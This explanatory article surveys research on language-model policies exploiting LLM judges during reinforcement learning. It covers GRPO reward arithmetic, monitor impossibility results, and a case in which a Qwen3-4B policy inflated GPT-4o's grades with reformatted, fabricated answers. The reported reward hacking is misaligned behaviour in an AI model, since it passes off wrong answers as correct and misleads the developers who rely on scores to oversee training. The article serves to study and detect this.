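# Detecting Grader Exploitation During Reinforcement Learning Training Runs

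## How a language model's verdict becomes the reward, and what exploiting it means

Grader exploitation can arise when one language model grades the answers another model learns from. The model in training sometimes produces wrong answers that the grader marks as correct. Those answers earn reward, so training makes them more common. Grader exploitation is a special case of reward hacking, the older term for a learning system raising its score without doing the task its designers intended.

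When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts, each answer receives a score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The model in training is the policy, and one complete response, including any reasoning and calls to outside tools, is a rollout. A judge is a language model that grades rollouts (the literature also uses "verifier", "grader" and "generative reward model"). The training judge's verdicts are the reward, while a held-out judge serves only as a check and its verdicts are never used to train the policy.

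### Why language models grade at all

Developers generally use a program to do the grading when one can. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one; for a coding problem, it runs the code against tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recommends such rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation. An exact check is a test of correctness that does not rely on a language model's opinion.

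Rules can reject correct answers that are written differently from the answer key, though. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours", and 90° when the key has 0.5π. In its tests, more than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but the rules also rejected many correct ones. Small differences in configuration can greatly change how many correct answers are accepted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of grading errors, cites an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms. The four configurations of common mathematics checkers it tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. A language model can usually tell that two such answers are the same.

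Other tasks have no answer key. No program can decide whether a short story is good or whether medical advice covers what a patient needs to hear. Developers used to handle such tasks with a reward model, a network that learns from many human comparisons to output a single number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later model from the same company, describes dropping the reward model. Rules and tests still grade the tasks that are easy to verify. The policy network itself judges the rest using written grading guidance, and it trains in both roles at once.

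### Three kinds of judge

A reference judge receives the question, the policy's answer and a known correct answer, and gives a verdict, normally yes or no, on whether the two answers match. In mathematics and science, it replaces or backs up a brittle rule.

A rubric judge works from a list of criteria written for one particular prompt, each with a weight, and marks every criterion as met or not met. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use the scoring convention of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. The reward is

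$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Negative weights penalise bad behaviour, and the best possible reward is 1. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medicines, and −4 for naming a dose without grounds. A response that advises emergency care and also names a dose earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooks the dose, the same response earns 0.625. One wrong verdict out of three has multiplied the reward by five.

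An overall-quality judge reads the prompt and the response, without a reference or a rubric, and gives one score, as DeepSeek-V3's reward model did for creative writing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubrics came into use partly to replace this single score with something more specific. But rubrics introduce a new fault, since a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a poor response if the rubric leaves out what matters. Gupta and Joshi distinguish this fault from wrong verdicts because a better judge fixes only wrong verdicts.

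A model often learns from several sources of reward. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, describes a reward system for more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria.

### One step of training

Most runs in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024, or a close variant. GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so it does not need a separate network to estimate the policy's expected reward.

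Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a reference judge as the only source of reward. Each step of their runs began with 32 prompts. The policy wrote eight rollouts for each prompt, 256 in all, and the judge gave every rollout a 1 or a 0. The algorithm then turned each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout stands above or below its own group of eight:

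$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy. It raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, though a clipping rule limits how far one step can move the policy. The updated policy then generates the next batch of rollouts.

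With rewards of 0 and 1 the advantage depends only on how many of the eight rollouts the judge accepted. Let $q$ be that share. The mean reward is $q$, and the variance, with the usual division by seven instead of eight, is $\tfrac{8}{7}q(1-q)$. An accepted rollout stands $1-q$ above the mean, so its advantage is

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

| Accepted out of eight | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
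|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The exact values depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by eight would give 2.65 instead of 2.47. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on how such algorithms update the policy, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. When the judge accepts all eight rollouts or none of them, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

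This calculation doesn't account for whether the judge was right. On a hard prompt, seven of eight rollouts might be genuine attempts that fail, while the eighth is an empty bracket that the judge accepts. The bracket gets an advantage of about 2.5, and the seven real attempts each get a negative advantage. On an easy prompt, where the judge also accepts six correct solutions and rejects one rollout, the same bracket would get about 0.35. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

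Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty by comparing hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of rollouts on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted rollout carried about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard set. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy came to exploit the judge only on the hard problems, and in none did it do so only on the easy ones. These results are limited because the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, and because the researchers had to plant degenerate answers by fine-tuning. The starting policy produced such answers too rarely (19 in 174,760 responses) for any judge to reward them often enough to matter.

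### Counting accepted errors

The acceptance rate is the share of rollouts that the training judge marks as correct. With a yes-or-no reward, it equals the mean reward, the curve that developers watch during a run. An accepted error is a wrong response that the judge marks as correct, and the hacked share is the share of accepted responses that are accepted errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines these terms formally for a judge that never rejects a correct answer, and shows that training maximises only the acceptance rate, so for a given acceptance rate the reward is the same whatever the hacked share.

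Suppose that early in a run the judge accepts 300 of 1,000 rollouts, 270 of them correct and 30 incorrect. The acceptance rate is 30% and the hacked share is 10%. Later the judge accepts 600 of 1,000, 240 of them correct and 360 incorrect. Mean reward has doubled and the hacked share has risen to 60%, but the policy solves fewer problems than before.

The hacked share can also mislead in the other direction. If the judge later accepts 900 rollouts, including 45 errors, the share has halved to 5% while the number of accepted errors has risen by half. Moya and colleagues therefore say a remedy should reduce the probability of an accepted error rather than the hacked share.

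A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses of a given kind that it accepts, and it can vary widely between kinds. One judge that Lyu and colleagues tested agreed with an exact check on about 98% of the policy's ordinary answers, but it accepted a lone "{" as correct for 63% of problems.

### Random mistakes and triggerable ones

Every judge makes mistakes, and many of them do little harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or response, such as a keyword or format. A policy can learn to produce a keyword that gets wrong answers accepted, but when errors are random, no keyword makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

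Random judge errors are fairly mild under GRPO because the algorithm subtracts the group mean, so only the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers counts. Suppose a judge randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A wrong answer then receives 0.2 on average and a right one 0.9, a gap of 0.7 compared with 1 for a perfect judge. The policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the gap is zero and there is nothing to learn. Above 100%, training favours wrong answers.

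Experiments broadly agree. In one that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But tolerance varies. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, which the arithmetic does not predict, and in other set-ups random flips lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Judges also add some noise even without making a clear mistake. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) notes that the spread of a judge's scores within a group reflects both real differences between responses and variation from the judge's nondeterministic output.

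Errors that the policy can trigger have quite different effects. Egashira and colleagues trained policies on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer, and planted a fault in the checker so that it accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began opening its responses with it but still did mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Training with a clean checker reached 85.6%.

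The stall follows from the last row of the table above. Once every rollout contains the trigger, the checker accepts all of them, all advantages are zero, and learning stops. Collapse also requires that the trigger belong to a bad way of solving the problem. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-word triggers and found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the starting policy already produced the trigger and on whether responses containing it tended to be right. Triggers that went with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common, but mostly died out before doing damage if they were rare.

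The checker's overall error rate before training predicted the quality of the final policy poorly. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true one. Removing the half of that interval above or below the true value lowered the initial error rate but made the final policy worse.

These faults were planted in a toy task, but the same has happened with judges whose faults nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94.26% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted them. They conclude from the 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Systematic errors that the policy cannot reproduce act much like noise. This conclusion looks sound for mathematics but much less certain elsewhere, because most of the tasks were mathematical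 and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi also take their central distinction from Egashira and colleagues, so the two works do not support it independently.

Results from rubric training are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. On the harder medical prompts, Plesner and colleagues compared candidate judges with stronger reference judges using F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Two candidates, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B, scored about 0.76. Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies in the study, but training with Qwen left the policy worse than it was before training. The experiment does not establish why, but it does show that a single agreement score measured before training is a weak basis for trusting a judge.

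### Exploitation and its onset

Exploitation is an increase in the errors a judge accepts, caused by training that reinforces them. It excludes mistakes the judge already makes at the first training step. The term does not imply intent, because a policy that happens to output a bracket the judge accepts, and gets a large advantage for it, can learn to produce more of them without planning to.

Onset is the training step at which the growth becomes measurable, so it depends on a chosen threshold. Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues had the policy answer 100 set-aside problems twice each. For each known type of degenerate answer, they counted the outputs that the judge accepted but an exact check showed to be wrong. They defined onset as the first of two consecutive evaluations in which that count was at least ten outputs out of 200 (5 percentage points) above its level at step 0. This rule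 screens out the judge's initial errors and chance rises in a single evaluation, but exploitation has been under way for a while before the rule detects it. In the main runs, between 234 and 804 responses with the successful pattern had earned reward before onset.

The exact check in this procedure stayed hidden from the policy and contributed nothing to the reward. Telling whether a judge is accepting errors requires some outside source of information like this, since Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough.

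## Why a judge's own scores cannot show that it is being exploited

A developer watching a run sees the acceptance rate but wants to know the accuracy. If the judge never rejects a correct response, the acceptance rate $p$ is the sum of two probabilities:

$$p = p_G + p_H$$

Here $p_G$ is the probability that the policy writes a correct response, and $p_H$ is the probability that it writes an accepted error. The reward depends only on the sum. Suppose acceptance rises from 0.40 to 0.70 in two different runs:

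| | Both runs, start | Run A, end | Run B, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Accepted errors | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Acceptance rate (mean reward) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hacked share | 10% | 57% | 6% |

Accuracy has nearly doubled in run B and fallen in run A, yet the two reward curves can be identical from start to finish.

Real judges also reject some correct responses, which adds another unknown. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the acceptance rate as

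$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

where $a$ is the accuracy, $m$ the share of correct responses that the judge rejects and $f$ its false-positive rate. The developer observes one number and has three to find. An acceptance rate of 0.70 fits a perfect judge and a policy that is right 70% of the time. It also fits a policy that is right 30% of the time, with a judge that accepts every correct response and 57% of the wrong ones.

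### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training called gradient flow. The policy's parameters change continuously, always in the direction that raises acceptance fastest, and there is no sampling noise. Under this rule acceptance can never fall, but correctness can. Write $h$ for the hacked share, so that $p_G = p(1-h)$, and put a dot over a quantity for its rate of change during training. Then

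$$\dot p_G = (1-h)\,\dot p - p\,\dot h$$

The first term is the correctness gained because the judge accepts more responses. The second is the correctness lost because errors make up more of what it accepts. Proposition 3.1 states that reward rises while correctness falls over some part of the run if and only if, at some moment, the loss is larger than the gain:

$$p\,\dot h > (1-h)\,\dot p$$

In run A, using the averages of the starting and final values, the gain is about 0.20 and the loss about 0.26, and the difference is the drop in correctness from 0.36 to 0.30. The hacked share can also grow while the policy improves. If acceptance had risen to 0.70, with 0.56 correct and 0.14 errors, the hacked share would have doubled to 20%, but correctness would have risen from 0.36 to 0.56.

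Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for the hacked share to grow. It sorts responses into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, $d$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in which a change of parameters raises that logarithm fastest. As long as all three groups have some probability, the hacked share grows exactly when

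$$(d_H - d_G)\cdot(d_G - d_N) \;+\; h\,\lVert d_H - d_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, if correct solutions sound slightly more confident than rejected ones, and accepted errors sound more confident still, an update towards confidence favours the accepted errors most. Negative leakage works against the bias and can outweigh it.

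A small simulation shows how the two terms compete. It had eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, few enough to compute every probability exactly, and acceptance always started at two thirds. With leakage of −1 at the start, the outcome depended on how common errors already were:

- With a hacked share of 10%, the bias was 0.4, and reward and correctness rose together.
- With 30%, the bias was 1.2, and correctness rose at first and then fell.
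- With 50%, the bias was 2.0, and correctness fell throughout.

The researchers then kept the hacked share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness began to fall after a brief rise when the initial leakage was +1, but kept rising when it was −3. So correctness can move in opposite directions in two runs that start with the same acceptance rate and hacked share. A developer can't use the formula to detect exploitation either, because computing both terms requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

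Moya and colleagues also ran GRPO on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds, acceptance on test prompts had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share, meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong, rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Each measure moved in the same direction in all five repetitions.

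This was an easy setting for exploitation. The researchers had already trained the model on demonstrations of hint-copying, so errors made up more than half of accepted responses before the first round. The checker was also a simple program, not a language model. The result shows how far reward and correctness can diverge, but it does not show how often a policy finds such an error without help.

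### Two worlds, one training record

A rising reward is therefore ambiguous, but a developer also has the training record, which holds every prompt, response and verdict. A monitor here is any procedure that decides from this record whether the judge is accepting errors. In their analysis, Moya and colleagues add the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients to the record, so that poor logging can't be the reason a monitor fails.

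The proof compares two imagined worlds. In one, every response that the judge accepts is correct, while in the other, some are wrong. Everything else is the same, including the judge, the starting policy, the training algorithm and the random choices.

At the first step, both runs draw the same prompts and the policy writes the same responses. The judge is a fixed function of the text it receives, so it gives the same verdicts in both runs. The algorithm then makes the same update, so both runs start the second step with the same policy. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two records are identical however long the runs last.

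A monitor cannot distinguish an honest run from an exploited one if both produce identical records (Proposition 4.1). It either raises a false alarm on the honest run or misses the exploited one. Adding randomness to the monitor doesn't help, because the chance of an alarm is still the same for both runs. A monitor that catches 80% of exploited runs would also raise a false alarm on 80% of the matching honest ones.

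Proposition 4.2 covers the case where a developer knows that the judge has made errors and wants to find them. Suppose the judge accepts four responses, A, B, C and D, of which only A and B are correct. Now suppose instead that only C and D are correct. The judge makes errors in both cases, and the record is the same. Any prediction about A is right in one case and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them the monitor is wrong with a probability of at least one half.

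Proposition 4.3 uses the same swap to show that the developer cannot be sure of reducing errors, even if they don't try to identify each one. An update that makes C and D less likely while protecting A and B has the opposite of its intended effect in the swapped world, and the developer cannot use the record to tell that world from the real one.

This limit applies to a common safeguard, the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy of itself. If $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them in nats, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference policy's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and reaches 100 points at 2 nats, beyond which it rules nothing out. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes two set-ups in which policies trained without a KL penalty were 5.0 to 15.8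 nats from their starting point when exploitation crossed the threshold for onset. To make the bound useful, a penalty would have to keep the policy much closer to its start, which would hold back good changes along with bad ones.

Moya and colleagues also tested a penalty on steep reward gradients in their simulated task. At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced errors without reducing correct responses at fewer than a quarter of the recorded times. When the labels for correct responses and errors were swapped, it never did. Training without a penalty achieved this result at 0% of recorded times under the original labels and 100% under the swapped ones, because it happened to favour the responses labelled correct after the swap. No setting achieved it under both labellings at the same time.

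The two-worlds argument has a precedent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies an agent whose observed reward may differ from the true reward. For every world, the paper constructs a mirror world in which the true reward is one minus the original, and it arranges the corruption so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. Any change in behavior that raises the true reward in one world therefore lowers it by the same amount in the other.

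Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The observed reward is high, but without further information the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking a cake. They were studying what the agent itself can learn, while the later paper is about what an outside monitor can detect.

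### Held-out questions without a held-out judge

Developers usually check for overfitting by testing a model on questions it didn't see in training. This can detect memorisation of the training questions, but it won't detect exploitation of the judge if the same judge also grades the test. A model that has learned to write in a way the judge wrongly accepts can do the same on new questions, and the judge will accept those answers too.

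Wang measured this effect directly. The experiments trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. At regular intervals, each policy answered 200 held-out problems, and Wang recorded both the training judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy from an exact check. Five of the set-ups give an idea of the range, with averages over repeated runs:

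| Training judge | Policy size | Acceptance, step 0 → 150 | True accuracy, step 0 → 150 | Accepted errors at step 150, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.17 |

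The last column, acceptance minus accuracy, is the minimum share of answers that were wrong but accepted, because the judge can't accept more correct answers than the policy wrote. Acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 set-ups where Wang logged it, but average accuracy didn't rise by more than 0.04 in any of the 12. Someone who saw only the judge's scores for the first row would conclude that the policy had improved from 62% to 100% on unseen problems.

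Accuracy could have stayed flat for reasons other than the judge's reward, so Wang repeated the recipe with the exact check as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems, which suggests that the judge's reward had held it back. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with the exact reward, so its failure to improve was not specific to the judge. However, its accuracy stayed at about 0.32 instead of collapsing as it had under the weakest judges, which suggests that those judges' rewards caused the collapse.

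Some of the early increase in reward also reflected a real gain in accuracy. In 11 of the 12 set-ups, the accuracy of the training rollouts rose at first, in one case from 0.51 to 0.74. In the four set-ups that Wang examined more closely, the policy was mostly sampling its most likely answer more consistently, and that answer had not become detectably more accurate. Wang's threshold for exploitation was the point where the judge's false-positive rate had moved 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. In 33 of 42 runs, exploitation crossed this threshold before the rollouts reached their period of highest accuracy. So even a real improvement in accuracy doesn't show that the judge is safe from exploitation.

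A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the judge's acceptance rate but does not change the difference between that rate and the model's accuracy. At an acceptance rate of 0.70, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 200 questions and about 0.3 percentage points with 20,000.

Grading the same answers several times averages out the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade one exploiting policy's answers five times. The scores had a standard deviation of about one percentage point, but all of them were far too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply heuristics such as repeated sampling, without modelling how often the judge is wrong. Its method includes the judge's error rates in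 the estimate.

That is a better approach, but during training the error rates have to be current. Zhou trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to prefer answers that the model itself judged correct. Before training, the model accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, and its overall pass rate on the GSM8K test set was 71.6%. After training, the pass rate was 93.8%. With the original error rates, Zhou's formula converts this to an accuracy of 92%. The true accuracy, measured by an exact check that was never used in the prompts or the training, was 20%, almost the same as before. The model was now accepting about 91% of wrong answers, so a correction based on the old rate would have made the false improvement look real.

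Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning, so there were many wrong answers the judge could accept. The difference between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions the policy gets wrong. When the same model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy on a related test, which capped the difference at 16 percentage points. The observed difference was about 9 points.

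### How far the argument reaches

Propositions 4.1 to 4.3 rule out a guarantee that holds in every world consistent with the verdicts. A particular monitor may still succeed on a particular task, depending on which assumptions hold in practice.

The assumption that the judge never rejects a correct response is a simplification. Dropping it doesn't make exploitation detectable from the judge's scores, because it only adds to the possibilities that the scores can't distinguish. Without the assumption, correctness can also fall even while accepted errors become rarer, if the policy stops writing correct answers that the judge used to reject.

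Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 rely on the idealised training rule, and their exact conditions may not hold for GRPO, which takes finite steps and samples responses. Proposition 4.1 relies much less on this rule, because its proof works for any algorithm that depends only on the record and random choices.

The analysis also assumes a fixed judge, but some judges, such as DeepSeek-V4's, train along with the policy. The step-by-step argument still seems to hold as long as the judge's changes depend only on the record. It no longer applies if developers retrain the judge on answers known to be correct, because those answers add outside information.

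The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the monitor knows nothing about correctness beyond the verdicts. One of Wang's examples shows why. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accepted the answer.

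The proof includes a possible world in which 31 is correct. Anyone who can add will rule that world out because the sum is 41, but they are using knowledge that isn't in the verdicts. Similarly, someone who sees the policy answer a math problem with a single "{" can tell that something has gone wrong without an answer key. Reading rollouts can therefore expose exploitation without contradicting the proofs, because the reader brings outside knowledge of what is correct to the recorded responses.

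A language model can also supply this knowledge, even if it is no stronger than the judge. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was prompted to recompute the solution while assessing the one in front of it, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The model could already do the arithmetic, but it made little use of that ability when it judged without answering first. Reading answers is much less useful when the reader lacks the relevant knowledge, as when someone without medical training reads a fluent answer that contains the wrong dose.

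Suspicion about a reward curve also depends on outside knowledge. A sudden jump can be a good reason to investigate because developers have some idea of how quickly models normally learn, but the jump alone doesn't rule out that the policy really has learned something.

Adding a second judge doesn't automatically solve this problem either. Its verdicts also depend on the text and not directly on the truth, so both judges could give the same verdicts even if different responses were correct. The developer needs some reason to think the second judge is right where the first is wrong.

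Everitt and colleagues show that their agents can learn the true reward if at least one source of feedback is known to be sound. The agents can also learn it if at most $k$ sources can be corrupt and more than $2k$ sources report on the same thing, because a majority vote then gives the right answer. With at most one corrupt source, three are enough. With no limit on corruption, an agent can't distinguish a world where every source is sound from one where they are all wrong in the same way.

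In a training run, several judges are informative to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes. An exact check comes closest to a source known to be sound, and Moya and colleagues propose using true correctness labels for a sample of accepted responses as a remedy. Developers who train with a reference judge already have the answer key for such a check. With rubrics or overall-quality scores, the outside information usually has to come from other judges or from people.

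## A test set graded by the training judge: a question-answering run

In early 2026 Jinyan Su was training language models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at answerable ones. *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su's April 2026 account, covers 16 GRPO runs, one for each pairing of four starting models with four task mixtures. One mixture contained only math problems, which a program could check. Another contained only questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several facts. The other two mixed both kinds with questions the model should decline.

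GPT-4o was the reference judge for HotpotQA and assigned the reward, using a long grading prompt that OpenAI had written for its SimpleQA benchmark. An answer earned 1 if GPT-4o judged it "correct" and 0 if it judged it "incorrect" or "not attempted".

Su evaluated the policies on samples of 150 questions from several benchmarks, including SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions. The policies never saw these questions in training, but GPT-4o, the judge used in training, also graded the answers here.

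### A jump in one run out of sixteen

One run trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% over the next few hundred. During that rise, its judged accuracy on HotpotQA went from about 30% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar rise.

A jump alone doesn't prove exploitation, but this one was hard to believe. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the birth date of an Algerian artist, and a model without search tools can only answer from memory. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 commercial models this way in *SimpleQA Verified*. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly, while GPT-5 answered 50.9% and GPT-4o 34.4%. Training on HotpotQA would not teach a much smaller model hundreds of unrelated facts.

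GPT-4o rewarded HotpotQA answers in 12 of the 16 runs, so a weakness in the judge was not enough by itself to cause the exploitation. Lyu and colleagues found that the pattern a policy exploits first depends on both how often the judge accepts it and how often the policy produces it. A measure combining the two identified this pattern in all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's false-positive rate alone identified it in 6. Perhaps the other policies in Su's runs seldom produced the style that GPT-4o favoured. Chance could also explain the difference, since there was only one run for each combination of model and mixture.

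### Matching answers against the reference

Su next used a simple program to test whether each response contained the reference answer or its significant words. These are the results on 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training:

| Policy | Contains the reference | Judged correct | Accepted answers that lack the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed tasks | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
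| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |

The last column estimates the hacked share. (The summary that opens the post gives 6.7% as the share of accepted answers containing the reference, but the table shows that it is a share of all answers. Among accepted answers the figure is about 15%.)

Before training, the judge accepted 8 answers, 7 of which contained the reference. After training on HotpotQA, it accepted 47, and again only 7 contained the reference. Accepted answers without the reference rose from 1 to 40, which accounts for the entire increase. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the answers, but only 16.0% contained the reference.

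The table shows a judged accuracy of 31.3% on SimpleQA, whereas the training curve reached about 95%. Su calls the table the cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the difference. The choice of questions can't explain it, since the standard error on 150 questions is about 4 percentage points. The later checks all used the snapshot, so the 95% peak remains undiagnosed. Even 31.3% is suspicious, because it would put this small model close to GPT-4o's score.

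Reference matching also makes mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer that is worded differently or a number that is close enough. SimpleQA Verified accepts 8,333 where the reference is 8,282, but a text match would not. *CLEV* (2025) reports false negatives of 17.0% to 34.7% and false positives of at most 0.7% for exact text matching, the strictest version. Looser matching misses fewer correct answers but accepts some wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the example of "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the correct answer is Hopper.

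These mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. The matching program would need to have missed about 40 correct answers among those the judge accepted from this policy, compared with at most one from the same model before training. The trained policy's answers were also much longer, which gave them more chances to include the reference by accident, but slightly fewer of them included it. Labelling the 40 answers by hand would show whether they were correct, but Su reports only reading outputs and doesn't say how many were wrong.

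The match rate can be useful for monitoring even if it differs from the true accuracy. If the matching program's errors stay roughly constant, so will the gap between the judged score and the match rate, and a growing gap is therefore a warning. Running this check at every checkpoint takes almost no compute, but it requires short reference answers.

### Grading the same answers again

Su's five repeat gradings all produced similarly high scores. GPT-4o accepted 32.0% to 34.0% of the policy's SimpleQA answers and 48.7% to 51.3% of its HotpotQA answers. It gave 95% to 97% of answers the same grade every time, though this consistency does not rule out bias in its grading.

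Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found this combination in a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts. Two of the judges, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for self-agreement on repeated gradings. But when they chose between two responses, the order of the responses influenced both judges. Their choices differed from an even split between the two positions by 19 and 13 percentage points.

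Small edits can reveal instability that grading the same material again misses. In *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 4B compared pairs of answers to search queries. It changed 0.3% to 0.4% of its verdicts when it regraded the same material, but 13.8% to 16.0% after edits that kept the meaning.

Repeated grading is more useful for finding answers that a judge grades inconsistently. Haas and colleagues had a model grade each response ten times with increased randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Many contained extra information, approximate numbers or hedging, so the researchers revised OpenAI's grading prompt to handle them. Su's training judge used the original prompt. But repeated grading would probably not have found the exploit, because GPT-4o accepted the same wrong answers almost every time.

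### Reformatting the answers

On HotpotQA, 59% of the exploiting policy's answers contained markdown headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The answers were also longer and had more bold text and bullet points. These counts don't show that GPT-4o rewarded these features.

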